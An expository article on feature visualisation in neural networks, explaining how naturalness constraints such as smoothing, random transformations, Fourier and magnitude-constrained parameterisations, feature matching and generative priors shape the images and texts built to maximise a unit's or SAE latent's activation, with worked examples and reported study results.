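# Fluency and naturalness constraints in visualising features of neural networks

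## What feature visualisation is, and what goes wrong without a constraint

Feature visualisation is a technique for finding out what a chosen part of a neural network responds to. A computer builds an image or a short text that makes that part respond as strongly as possible, and a person then studies the result for clues. Papers on image networks often call the technique activation maximisation, and some papers on language models call it dreaming. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, trace the idea to neuroscience. In the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat various images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for bars of light at certain angles. With an artificial network, researchers don't have to guess which images to test, because they can use the network's equations to calculate how to change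 an image to increase the response.

Without further guidance, this procedure tends to produce noise instead of pictures and gibberish instead of sentences. Researchers therefore add naturalness constraints, which are rules or penalties that push the constructed input towards real images or text. They claim that these constraints help the search find strong responses and make the results easier to understand.

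### Units, directions and SAE latents

A neural network is a calculation made up of many small, similar steps called units, or neurons. As Zettlemoyer explains in *NN review and Neural LMs*, a set of university lecture slides, a unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The output is the unit's activation for that input. Units are arranged in layers. The first layer takes in the pixels of an image or numerical codes for pieces of text, and each later layer takes in numbers from earlier ones. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed, so the activations depend only on the input.

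A feature is a property of the input, such as a curved edge or a mention of a dog, that something inside the network responds to. Many units respond to more than one feature. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) show a unit in the image classifier GoogLeNet that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies. They suggest treating the activations of a layer as coordinates, so that each input is a point in an "activation space", each unit is an axis of that space, and any weighted mixture of units is a direction in it. The activation of a direction is how far the input's point lies along it. When they added a unit for "black and white" to a unit for mosaics, the visualisation of the combined direction showed black and white mosaics.

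The usual explanation for mixed units is superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A layer of 1,000 units has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another. If it carries 5,000 features, some of their directions must overlap, and reading off one feature picks up a little of the others. The overlap does limited harm as long as few features are present at once. (Superposition is not the only route to a mixed unit. Features whose directions are at right angles to one another also look mixed if those directions do not line up with the units.)

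Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are used to separate such directions. An SAE is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first, which stays frozen. In the notation of *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026), it turns a list of activations `h` into a much longer list `z = f(Wh + b)` and then rebuilds `h` from `z`. It is trained to rebuild `h` accurately while keeping nearly all entries of `z` at zero for any given input. Each entry of `z` is an SAE latent and, like a unit, has an activation for every input.

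*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) uses SAEs with about 16,000 latents per layer on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model from 2024. One latent responds to text about the Marvel films, another to words like "bit" and "little", and another to descriptions of magnets. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) provides ready-made SAEs for every layer of the newer Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. Its showcase example is a latent that seems to represent online scams and fraudulent emails.

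In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) describe SAE latents as attractive targets for visualisation because each one ideally stands for a single concept, making it more precise than a neuron. A label like "the magnet latent" is still best read as a hypothesis. Shi and colleagues point out that an SAE can split one feature of the network into several latents, and that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common tests.

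### The objective

Write `f(x)` for the activation of the chosen unit, direction or SAE latent when the input is `x`. Feature visualisation is then the search for

`x* = argmax f(x)`

that is, for the input `x*` with the highest activation among all possible inputs. Erhan, Bengio and others posed the problem in this form in 2009. For images, Nguyen and colleagues describe the simplest way to attack it:

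1. Start from an image of random pixels.
2. Compute the gradient, which gives, for every pixel, how much the activation would change if that pixel's value rose slightly.
3. Move all the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the activation.
4. Repeat until the activation passes some threshold or the allotted steps run out.

Feature visualisation uses nearly the same calculation as training a network, but it changes the image and keeps the weights frozen. *SALVE* (2025) applies this procedure to SAE latents in an image model.

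The procedure is not guaranteed to reach `x*`, because it can stop at a local optimum, an input that no small change improves even though better inputs exist elsewhere.

Text makes the search harder. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A pixel can be made slightly brighter, but a token cannot be made slightly more like another token. Searches over text therefore swap whole tokens and measure the activation after each swap. Each swap is a large change, and sometimes the activation would rise only if two tokens were swapped together.

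### Constructed inputs and dataset examples

An alternative is to run the network over a large collection of real images or texts and keep those that produce the highest activations. These are called dataset examples, and they remain the standard tool for language models.

Their main weakness is ambiguity. Nguyen and colleagues note that if a unit responds strongly to a photograph of a bird on a branch, the photograph alone does not show whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch. More photographs help only if some of them show birds without branches. Similarly, if all the passages on a topic in a text collection are in French, they cannot show whether a latent responds to the topic or the language. A constructed input starts from nothing, so in principle it contains only what raised the activation. Olah and colleagues describe this advantage as separating causes from things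 that merely correlate with them.

Constructing inputs can also reveal triggers that rarely appear in a collection of real texts. In *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) studied a neuron in the language model Pythia-12B that responds to phrases introducing an example. Using their search method, EPO, they found that the neuron also responds to the misspelling "exmaple", and that combining phrases, as in "i.e. for example", activates it more strongly than either phrase alone. Finding "exmaple" in real texts would have required scanning a large dataset.

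The methods also differ in how much compute they need. Scanning a corpus takes a lot, but one scan serves thousands of features, whereas construction has to be run separately for each one. Thompson and colleagues needed about 200 seconds per run on one graphics processor, and Cardoso and colleagues about 80. Construction therefore takes less compute for a handful of features, and dataset examples take less for a survey of a whole model.

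Dataset examples have two advantages, though. They are certain to be realistic inputs, and they are varied, so a researcher can look at weak and moderate activations as well as the strongest. Constructing an image usually produces one extreme case, which can mislead. One constructed image in *Feature Visualization* showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. When Olah and colleagues made the search produce several different images, some had no eyes and one curved upwards, so fur texture became the better guess. Dataset examples supported this, and they included a spoon with much the same colour and texture as dog fur.

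The "example" neuron in Pythia responds mainly to phrases about examples when its activation is above 5, but Thompson and colleagues found many unrelated prompts that produce activations up to 5. Anyone who saw only the top prompts would therefore get a neat account of the neuron that is wrong for much of its ordinary behaviour.

### What an unconstrained search returns

Nguyen and colleagues ran the plain procedure on the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an early image classifier. The network classified the finished image as a bell pepper, but a person sees only high-frequency noise, a pattern in which values change sharply from one pixel to the next. Olah and colleagues got similar results and could not remove the noise by tuning the step size. If the procedure runs long enough, some of what the unit genuinely detects tends to appear, but the noise still dominates.

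Without a constraint, feature visualisation on text produces gibberish. Cardoso and colleagues used GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which swaps one token at a time with no regard for readability, and it usually returned strings that mixed languages, scripts, punctuation and fragments of words. Thompson and colleagues varied how much readability counted in their search, and found that less readable text could activate a neuron more strongly. For one neuron in Pythia-12B, the fairly readable "HRC) and other discoursing agencies. In Chap" produced an activation of 2.59, while the strongest result, "OPLE COURT) st Additional Attours shinelicense Copyright Sent", reached 6.71.

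This happens partly because natural images make up a tiny fraction of possible inputs. A colour image of 227 by 227 pixels consists of 154,587 numbers, and almost every way of filling them in looks like television static. Training shaped the network's activations on photographs but included no static, so it never corrected high activations on static. Most of the inputs available to an unrestricted search are therefore ones that training never corrected.

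Counting does not explain why the noise is high-frequency. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, attribute this to the gradient, which often has large high-frequency components. Natural images consist mostly of low frequencies, so each step moves the image away from them. Olah and colleagues trace part of the effect to the operations that shrink an image from layer to layer in image networks, which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient, but they say they do not fully understand it. The noise is closely related to adversarial examples, such as a photograph of a school bus that a network labels "ostrich" after changes a person would barely notice.

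An extreme activation is therefore weak evidence that the input resembles what the network ordinarily responds to. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) gives an example from a model that predicts human brain activity. For the brain's face area, a constructed image produced a predicted response about four times as large as a portrait photograph did. This ratio does not measure how much the image resembles a face. The paper interprets the result as the search finding a point in input space that matches the model's face-related directions better than photographs can.

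### Cross-entropy and perplexity

Language models provide a standard measure of how unnatural a text is. Given the beginning of a text, a language model gives a probability for every token that could come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text begins "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "that" a probability of 0.08. The surprise of a token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so it is 0.82 for "all" and 2.53 for "that". If "all" comes next and the model then gives "the" a probability of 0.77, the surprise of "the" is 0.26.

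Cross-entropy is the average surprise per token. For the continuation "all the", it is (0.82 + 0.26) / 2 = 0.54. Perplexity is `e` raised to the cross-entropy, here about 1.7. It carries the same information, but can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing among at each step.

Real text is far less predictable than a famous phrase, especially in short pieces, where the model has little context. Thompson and colleagues measured twelve-token slices of the Pile, a large text corpus, and found a mean cross-entropy of 3.7, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 40. The standard deviation was 1.1, so a slice one standard deviation above the mean has a cross-entropy of 4.8 and a perplexity of about 121. They treat anything below 6 as within the range of ordinary text. The "discoursing agencies" prompt has a cross-entropy of 4.4, and the "OPLE COURT" prompt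 has one of 12.0. A model that gave 50,000 tokens equal probability would score any text at 10.8, so the second prompt is less probable than it would be if its tokens were picked uniformly at random.

The same quantity makes the counting argument precise for text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 2.4 × 10^56 possible twelve-token strings. A string with a cross-entropy of 6 or less has a probability of at least `e^-72`. Since probabilities cannot add up to more than one, at most `e^72` strings, or about 1.9 × 10^31, can have a cross-entropy that low, which is fewer than one in 10^25 of the possible strings.

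However, low cross-entropy does not guarantee good prose. Graham and colleagues observe that very low values often come from a single repeated word, which is easy to predict but meaningless.

### Two purposes for a constraint

A constraint usually takes the form of a penalty. The search maximises `f(x) − λR(x)` rather than `f(x)` alone, where `R(x)` is larger for less natural inputs and `λ` sets how much naturalness counts. For images, `R` might measure roughness; for text, it is usually cross-entropy. Cardoso and colleagues distinguish two things such a penalty might achieve.

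Regularisation, in their sense, means keeping the search out of poor local optima. The idea is that gibberish regions of the input space contain many narrow peaks where a search gets stuck at a low activation, and that a penalty smooths these over and leaves a clearer path to high activations. Interpretability means excluding results that activate the feature strongly but from which a person learns nothing about it, or that are unrelated to the pattern the feature normally responds to. Graham and colleagues make a similar point when they suggest that fluent inputs reveal more about the underlying mechanisms.

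A penalty can improve either the activations a search finds or the interpretability of its results without improving the other. By definition, no input has a higher activation than `x*`, so a penalty can raise the activations found only if the unpenalised search falls short of `x*`. Whether it falls short, and whether the penalty then helps, depends on the search method and the feature. A penalty can make the results easier to read even if the unpenalised search reaches `x*`, and may be worth having for that reason even if it lowers every activation. It might also help the search find a higher activation where the text is as baffling as before.

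## Smoothness, jitter and frequency limits for images

The earliest naturalness constraints for images rely on a few regularities of photographs. Extremely bright or dark pixels are rare, neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, and a photograph of a dog still shows a dog after a shift of a few pixels. Researchers encoded these regularities by hand, either as a penalty `R(x)` or as an operation that alters the image between steps of the search. Each constraint suppresses some artefacts but also removes some detail that belongs in a real image.

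### Limits on pixel intensity

The plain objective does not keep pixel values within the range of a photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, point out that this matters most in networks without normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a standard range. In such a network, doubling the pixel values roughly doubles the activations. The search can then keep raising the activation by increasing the contrast, without making the picture more informative.

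*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) uses L2 decay, which multiplies every pixel value by a number slightly below one after each step. Pixel values here measure the difference from the average training image, so each pixel drifts back towards that average unless the gradient keeps pushing it away. This stops a few extreme pixels from dominating the picture. Mahendran and Vedaldi instead penalise each pixel by its intensity raised to the sixth power, so doubling the intensity multiplies the penalty by 64. They also forbid intensities above twice the typical value. This limit was not enough by itself, because many pixels settled at the maximum.

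Intensity limits weaken real strong contrast, such as a glint on metal, but most photographs contain little of it, so little of value is lost. However, the limits do not reduce noise of moderate intensity.

### Total variation and blurring

Total variation measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. If `x[i, j]` is the value in row `i` and column `j` of a greyscale image, it is

`TV(x) = Σ ( (x[i, j+1] − x[i, j])² + (x[i+1, j] − x[i, j])² )^(β/2)`

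where the sum runs over all pixels. The standard version has `β = 1`. The table gives the totals for five images of three by three pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white. A missing neighbour at the border counts as no difference.

| Image | Rows | TV, β = 1 | TV, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform black | 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sharp edge | 0 0 1 / 0 0 1 / 0 0 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Gradual edge | 0 ½ 1 / 0 ½ 1 / 0 ½ 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
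| Single white pixel | 0 0 0 / 0 1 0 / 0 0 0 | 3.41 | 4 |
| Checkerboard | 0 1 0 / 1 0 1 / 0 1 0 | 9.66 | 12 |

In the checkerboard, four pixels have both a right-hand and a lower neighbour. Each differs from both neighbours by 1, so it contributes √2, or about 1.41. Four more pixels have only one such neighbour and contribute 1 each, and the last pixel contributes nothing. The total is 4√2 + 4, or about 9.66, which is about three times the total for the edge. A search that subtracts total variation therefore penalises high-frequency noise more strongly than edges.

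When the exponent `β` is 1, a sharp edge is penalised no more than a gradual one, so edges survive. However, isolated dots are also penalised lightly. In an image with 100 rows, a full-height vertical edge has a penalty of 100, while a single white pixel has a penalty of only 3.41. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that `β = 1` left spikes in their images. Raising `β` to 1.5 or 2 removed the spikes but blurred the picture, as the table suggests, since at `β = 2` a gradual edge has half the penalty of a sharp one. Values below 1 match the statistics of real photographs better but make the spikes worse. Mahendran and Vedaldi chose `β = 2`.

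Blurring the image is an alternative to an explicit penalty. Every few steps, Yosinski and colleagues apply a slight Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. *Understanding Regularization to Visualize Convolutional Neural Networks* (Baust, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) shows that blurring the whole image after each step is equivalent to adding a penalty on squared differences between neighbours, which is the `β = 2` case above. A line that appears at step 10 goes through every later blur, so it survives only if the gradient keeps restoring it.

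Both methods suppress high frequencies in general, so they weaken edges, hair and fine texture along with noise. A bilateral filter reduces the damage by averaging each pixel mainly with neighbours of similar value, which preserves edges. Another option is to blur the gradient instead of the image, so that each change is blurred only once.

The best amount of smoothing seems to depend on the network. Baust and colleagues tested this on a related task, reconstructing 1,000 photographs from one network's activations and using a second network to classify the results. For reconstructions from VGG19, an older network, the second network classified 44.0% correctly with total variation and 13.8% with a heavier scheme that smooths both the image and the gradient. For the deeper DenseNet121, the heavier scheme did better, with 10.4% correct against 5.9% for total variation, and it also produced the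 most natural-looking reconstructions.

### Random shifts, rotations and scalings

Transformation robustness shifts, rotates or rescales the image by a small random amount at every step before measuring the activation. Over many steps, the search maximises the average of `f(τ(x))` over random transformations `τ`, so an image scores highly only if slightly altered copies of it also produce high activations.

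*Feature Visualization* gives a typical sequence of transformations, in which the image is shifted by up to 16 pixels, rescaled by up to 5%, rotated by up to 5 degrees, and shifted again by up to 8 pixels. Noise that raises an activation often does so only when it lines up exactly with the grid on which the network samples the image. A small shift breaks that alignment, but an eye or a curve still raises the activation afterwards. Unlike blurring, shifting can also sharpen a picture. When Mahendran and Vedaldi added random shifts to their visualisation of the "tree frog" output of AlexNet, an early image classifier, the structures in the picture became larger and crisper.

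Transformation robustness wrongly removes anything whose effect depends on exact position, angle or size. Shifts of a few pixels probably remove little of this. The problem grows with newer networks, because deeper models need more and larger transformations to remove the noise.

These constraints act on local properties, so none of them makes an image coherent as a whole. Nguyen and colleagues note that a visualisation of "bell pepper" often shows several scattered pieces of pepper rather than one pepper. The network may have learned only local cues such as shiny green skin. The search may also be responsible, since adding another patch of green skin raises the activation more easily than assembling a whole pepper. Researchers have tried restricting changes to the centre of the image, or starting from an average of real photographs instead of random pixels. Both help somewhat but add more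 settings to choose.

### From no constraint to dataset examples

*Feature Visualization* orders these methods by how strongly they restrict the search. The unconstrained search comes first and returns something close to an adversarial example. Penalties on high frequencies come next, then transformation robustness, then learned models of natural images, such as image generators. Dataset examples come last because choosing among real photographs is the strictest constraint.

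Weakly constrained images may have little to do with how the network behaves on photographs. Stronger constraints make the images look realistic, but can also introduce things that tend to accompany the feature in real images rather than being part of it.

Images from Baust and colleagues show why weak constraints are useful. They visualised the "king crab" output of VGG19 using only smoothing and slight shifts, and some of the results showed people in the background holding the crab, as in the training photographs. Smoothing and shifts contain no information about people, so the people must have come from the network, which is good evidence that it associates them with king crabs. If a model of natural photographs had helped to draw the images, the people might have come from that model instead.

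### Penalties and parameterisations

Some methods that reduce noise do not penalise it. They change the coordinates in which the search takes its steps.

A one-dimensional example shows how a penalty differs from a change of coordinates. If the activation is `−(x − 10)²`, it is highest at `x = 10`, and subtracting a penalty of `x²` moves the best point to `x = 5`. If we instead drop the penalty, write `x = 2z` and search over `z`, the best point is `z = 5`, which is still `x = 10`. Only the speed changes, because a gradient step with the same learning rate now moves `x` four times as far. When the activation has many peaks, a change of coordinates can also change which peak the search reaches, but it doesn't change which image is best.

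*Feature Visualization* searches for images in the Fourier basis, which represents an image as a sum of waves of brightness. Low frequencies give broad shading and high frequencies give fine detail. Low frequencies dominate in photographs, so the paper scales the coordinates so that every frequency has equal energy in them. Each step of the search then changes the broad shading a lot and the fine detail only a little. Red, green and blue values also tend to rise and fall together in photographs, so the paper measures this correlation in the training images and searches in coordinates that remove it.

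The resulting pictures looked much better and took shape faster, although Olah and colleagues caution that a fair comparison is difficult because each method has its own settings. They could not tell whether the new coordinates only speed up the search or also lead it to different optima. Without them, the search was still improving after exponentially more steps, which suggests that it was merely slow. Yet the coordinates alone seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns. These observations could both be true, because slowing the growth of high frequencies has much the same effect as penalising them if the search stops before they build up.

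Later evidence fits the reading that Fourier coordinates slow the noise down but don't guarantee against it. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, applied the Fourier method to a vision transformer (ViT), a newer type of network that processes an image as a set of patches. They made ten visualisations for each of 1,000 classes and averaged their frequencies. The images had far more high-frequency energy than photographs do, a problem the method had not shown on older networks such as VGG.

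This distinction matters for the claim that constraints help the search. Unlike a penalty, a change of coordinates does not change the objective, so it may lead to higher activations without a trade-off.

### MACO: fixing the magnitudes

Fel and colleagues responded with a stricter rule. Each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is where its crests fall. Research on human vision suggests that people recognise objects mainly by phase. Their method, MACO (Magnitude Constrained Optimization), therefore fixes every magnitude at its average over a large set of photographs and searches over the phases alone:

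`x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))`

`r` holds the fixed magnitudes, `φ` holds the phases, and `F⁻¹` turns the waves back into an image. Fixing the magnitudes halves the number of values to optimise and removes the need to tune a weight `λ`. High frequencies cannot build up, however long the search runs. MACO also transforms the image with random crops and added noise.

MACO is a constraint, not just another choice of coordinates, because it excludes almost every image, including almost every real one. It could not exactly reproduce a photograph of a clear sky, which has less fine detail than the average photograph, or of a gravel path, which has more. Fel and colleagues accept that an informative visualisation may sometimes need to depart from the natural spectrum, for instance to expose a spurious feature.

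A comparison of MACO with the Fourier method used 500 class visualisations from each of three networks: ViT, a variant called FlexiViT, and ResNetV2. MACO reduced the distance between a visualisation and real images of its class, as measured inside the network, by 19% on FlexiViT, 40% on ViT and 32% on ResNetV2. It improved FID, which compares the overall statistics of a set of constructed images with those of photographs, by only 2 to 8%. Six other classifiers assigned 48 to 97% of MACO's images to the intended class, depending on the pair of networks, against 20 to 64% of the Fourier images.

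The paper also measured how much each component reduces the activation, which is the network's score for the target class. The figures below are for FlexiViT.

| Method | Activation | FID (lower is closer to photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier, no transformations | 12.4 | 312.5 |
| Fourier, ten transformations | 3.22 | 259.0 |
| MACO, no transformations | 11.7 | 324.5 |
| MACO, crops and noise | 5.12 | 211.0 |

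By itself, fixing the magnitudes barely lowers activation, but it does not bring the images closer to photographs on this measure. The transformations account for most of the gain in realism and most of the lost activation. With transformations, MACO achieves both greater realism and higher activation than the Fourier method, so choosing a better constraint can improve realism without lowering activation. Still, the highest activations in the table come from the least constrained searches.

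Fel and colleagues also showed participants two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and asked which copy the network would favour. One group saw Fourier visualisations, two groups saw versions of MACO, and a control group saw no visualisation. Each person answered 57 questions covering 19 classes and three networks, and the analysis used data from 174 people. The odds of a correct answer were about 2.5 times as high with the better version of MACO as in the control group. The Fourier visualisations gave no significant advantage over having no visualisation.

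This is a real improvement, but the test was fairly easy. All the units were outputs for named classes such as "broccoli" and "cowboy boot", so someone who recognised the object in the visualisation could answer by choosing the copy in which it was more visible. The experiment shows that MACO makes classes easier to recognise in newer networks, but it did not test whether MACO helps with units inside the network, which have no class name to guess.

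### VITAL: matching the features of real images

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, go much further towards realism. Their method constructs an image whose features have the same distribution as those of 50 reference images, instead of maximising the activation. The reference images are either photographs of the class or the image patches that most activate the chosen unit.

The method compares the distributions of activations in the constructed and reference images by sorting them. Suppose a channel (one unit applied at every position in the image) has activations of 3, 9 and 1 at three positions in the constructed image, and that the sorted activations in the reference images average 1, 2 and 4. The smallest value should then be 1, the middle one 2 and the largest 4, so the targets for the three positions are 2, 4 and 1. The search reduces the squared differences from these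 targets across many channels and several layers. This discourages repetition, because an image with twenty dog faces has too many high activations in the face channels, however strongly it activates the "dog" output. Small total variation and L2 penalties remove leftover noise.

For units inside the network, VITAL also weights each activation by its estimated relevance to the chosen unit. Without this step, a unit for birds' beaks might produce a picture full of grass, because birds often stand on grass.

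The table shows results for class visualisations of ResNet50. CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with captions, provided an independent evaluation. DeepInversion is an earlier method that also uses feature statistics.

| Images | Recognised by ResNet50 | Recognised by CLIP | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% | – |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 58.8 |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | 35.8 |
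| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 360.7 |
| Fourier | 21.3% | 6.7% | 422.4 |

On one vision transformer, CLIP recognised VITAL's images slightly more often than real photographs (68.2% against 64.8%). The results may overstate VITAL's advantage over MACO, partly because FID measures resemblance to the features of photographs, which is close to what VITAL optimises. MACO also does far worse here than in the tests by Fel and colleagues, where other classifiers recognised most of its images. The networks and image sizes differed between the tests, which evidently matters, since ResNet50 recognised only 2.1% of MACO's images when Görgün and colleagues made them larger.

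Their results for 90 units inside ResNet50 are more surprising. They compared constructed images with the 50 photographs that most activated each unit. In random pairings, the constructed image produced the higher activation 26% of the time for MACO, 31% for the Fourier method and 56% for VITAL, the only one of the three that is not designed to maximise activation. A strong constraint can thus lead to higher activations than a weak one, at least when the weakly constrained search works as poorly as it did here.

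In one study, 58 people rated how well class visualisations fitted a word and how well visualisations of internal units fitted a set of photographs, then described some images in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks. In a second study, 42 people took the covered-photograph test. For internal units, they chose correctly 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the Fourier method. These differences are much smaller than CLIP's scores suggest. They are also hard to interpret without a figure for people who saw no visualisation. In a pilot for the MACO study, which covered the photographs slightly differently, people without a visualisation were right 83% of the time.

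A larger problem is that some of what a VITAL image shows comes from the reference photographs. Görgün and colleagues tested this by adding unrelated images to the reference set. With 20 unrelated images, CLIP's recognition rate fell from 66.6% to 47.3%. The pictures had changed considerably, but ResNet50 still recognised more than 99% of them.

The mushroom class "agaric" shows what this can hide. The standard class visualisation showed the whole mushroom. When Görgün and colleagues added the relevance weights, only the cap and the colour of its spores remained, which suggests that the network does not use the stem. They describe a trade-off between how easily people can understand a visualisation and how faithful it is to the network's reasoning. Their main results for class visualisations use the more understandable version, without the weights.

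### Choosing constraints by eye

Researchers have mostly chosen the settings for the methods above by looking at the resulting images. Yosinski and colleagues tried random combinations of constraints to find images that were easier to interpret. *Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data* (2022) reports trying different constraints and settings to obtain "meaningful" results. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that the images differ significantly depending on the constraint, and that people cherry-pick them.

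*"I know it when I see it"* (Offert, 2017) makes this a general objection. It calls regularisation a "pre-interpretation" because the constraint translates the network's internal state into terms that people find natural before anyone looks at the image. An image that seems intuitively right therefore partly reflects what the researcher was willing to accept.

Smoothing is most likely to mislead when a network relies on something that looks like an artefact. Suppose a network trained on brain scans from two hospitals has learned to detect a faint grid that one hospital's scanner leaves behind. An accurate visualisation would show the grid, but a researcher who expected anatomy would probably take it for noise and increase the smoothing until it disappeared. The picture would then look better but omit the most important fact about the network.

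There is some evidence on the other side. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) varied the strength of the constraints on three standard classifiers and found the visualisations broadly stable. However, it used common, easily recognised classes, which are the least likely to mislead a researcher. Mahendran and Vedaldi asked 13 people unfamiliar with this line of research to judge images instead of relying on their own judgement. The participants compared images reconstructed from a network's activations with no, weak or strong regularisation, and chose the one whose content was easier to understand. Some regularisation was better at every layer tested, and strong regularisation was clearly better for the deepest. This confirms that non-specialists share the preference, but the participants judged whether they could make out the content, not whether it was true of the network.

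Numerical measures such as FID and CLIP's recognition rate make the choice less subjective, but they also give higher scores to images that resemble photographs or recognisable objects. The hidden grid would score badly on both. A better check is to repeat a visualisation under several constraints that remove different things, and to trust most the patterns that appear in all of them. If a pattern disappears under smoothing but remains under random shifts, it may be a real high-frequency feature. The researcher can test this by adding the pattern to ordinary images and measuring the activation.

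## Learned models of natural images as a constraint

Hand-made penalties describe only simple properties of photographs, such as how much neighbouring pixels differ. A trained image generator captures far more. From a large set of photographs it has learned that a candle has a wick and that a dog has one head, and the images it draws mostly follow these regularities. If the search can return only images that the generator draws, it needs no separate rules against noise or scattered fragments. Papers in this field call such a model a prior, because it describes what natural images look like before anyone considers the network under study. (A language model plays the same role for text.)

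### Searching a generator's codes

*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016), by Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, introduced the idea. A generator `G` turns a code `h`, a list of 4,096 numbers, into an image. The search changes the code and leaves the pixels to the generator:

`h* = argmax f(G(h)) − R(h)`

At each step, the generator produces an image from the current code, the studied network processes the image, and the gradient passes back through both networks to the code. The penalty `R` now applies to the code and can be mild. A small change to the code alters many pixels together, so a whole candle can move or grow.

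As Nguyen and colleagues explain in their survey, the generator learned to reconstruct a photograph from the 4,096 activations it produces in one of CaffeNet's later layers. A competing network was learning to tell the generator's images from real ones, which pushed the generator towards realism. The resulting visualisations had more natural colours and more coherent objects than those from earlier methods, but little variety. The visualisations for a given unit tended to resemble the nine real photographs that activated it most.

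*Plug & Play Generative Networks* (2016) extended the method with a learned model of which codes are likely and added a little random noise at every step. These changes produced more varied images for all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

A generator also makes it practical to maximise a class's probability instead of its raw score. Maximising the raw score for "hartebeest" tends to raise the score for "impala" as well, because the two antelopes look alike. The probability is more selective because it falls when another class's score rises. With weak constraints, however, the search can raise the probability by lowering the other classes' scores without producing a better image of a hartebeest. According to *Feature Visualization*, strong regularisation with a generator fixes this problem.

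### Detail that comes from the prior

The main objection to learned priors, which *Feature Visualization* raised in 2017, is that it is hard to tell which parts of the picture came from the studied network and which from the prior. A generator has to fill the whole image. If a unit responds only to a small bright flame, a generator trained on photographs will probably still draw the candle, the table and the dark room, because these usually appear with flames in photographs. A strong prior therefore reduces the advantage that constructed inputs have over dataset examples.

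In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) generated images that activated one SAE latent of a vision model, and gradually added a second goal of matching a written description of a great white shark. The match with the description rose from about 4 to 41 on their scale and the content of the images changed markedly, but the activation stayed between 16 and 18. Very different images can therefore activate a feature about equally, and whatever else guides the search determines which of them appears. Ordinary visualisations have no added description, but the generator still tends to produce whatever was common in its training photographs.

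### Steering a diffusion model through words

Most recent methods use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing it over many steps. Stable Diffusion, a widely used example, also takes a written prompt describing the image.

Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, search over the words of that prompt:

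1. BERT, a language model that fills in blanks, completes a template that begins "a picture of a" and has up to six blanks. A list of 768 adjustable numbers in front of the template influences its choice of words.
2. Stable Diffusion draws an image from the completed prompt.
3. The classifier under study processes the image and gives an activation.
4. The gradient runs back through all three networks to the 768 numbers, and the search adjusts them.

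The gradient is very weak after such a long path. DEXTER therefore records which word in each blank has produced the best average result so far, and rewards BERT for predicting that word. To test this reward, Carnemolla and colleagues generated 100 images from each final prompt and counted how many the classifier assigned to the intended class. Over 30 ImageNet classes, the average was 75% with the reward and 12% without it.

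A prompt containing only the class name scored 65%, so the search helps, though results varied a lot between classes. Nearly all the gain came from 15 classes for which the classifier relies on surroundings rather than the object. On those classes, DEXTER scored 63% and the name alone scored 43%. On 15 classes that the classifier recognises by the object itself, the scores were 88% and 86%. "Dog sled" belongs to the first group. None of the classifier's five most important features for that class corresponds to a sled, which a researcher would not learn by asking for pictures of dog sleds.

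DEXTER's images also show that a search restricted to words favours properties that have common names and leaves out others. In a study, 100 participants compared generated images with the region of a photograph that a feature responds to. They more often saw a match in meaning or context with DEXTER, and more often saw a match in shape, colour or texture with DiffExplainer, an earlier method whose optimised prompts need not correspond to real words.

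In one of their two replies to the objection about priors, Carnemolla and colleagues started the search from a deliberately wrong word, such as "lion" for the tiger class. The final score was 77%, about the same as from a random start. The search can therefore recover from a bad first word, but the test does not show what Stable Diffusion adds to a good one. Given the word "patio", Stable Diffusion may well draw chairs and potted plants whether or not the classifier responds to them.

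The second, more relevant test uses DEXTER's written reports on the classifier, which a language model produces from captions of DEXTER's images. Carnemolla and colleagues added visual cues from these reports to the plain prompt. If a cue only reflected the generator's biases, adding it should not help the classifier recognise the class. The average score rose from 65% to 81%, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 25 percentage points for the gain. The score rose for 20 classes and fell for three. For seven it was already 100%, so it could not rise. The only clear fall was for "rifle", where adding people in dark clothing, jackets and sunglasses lowered the score from 85% to 68%.

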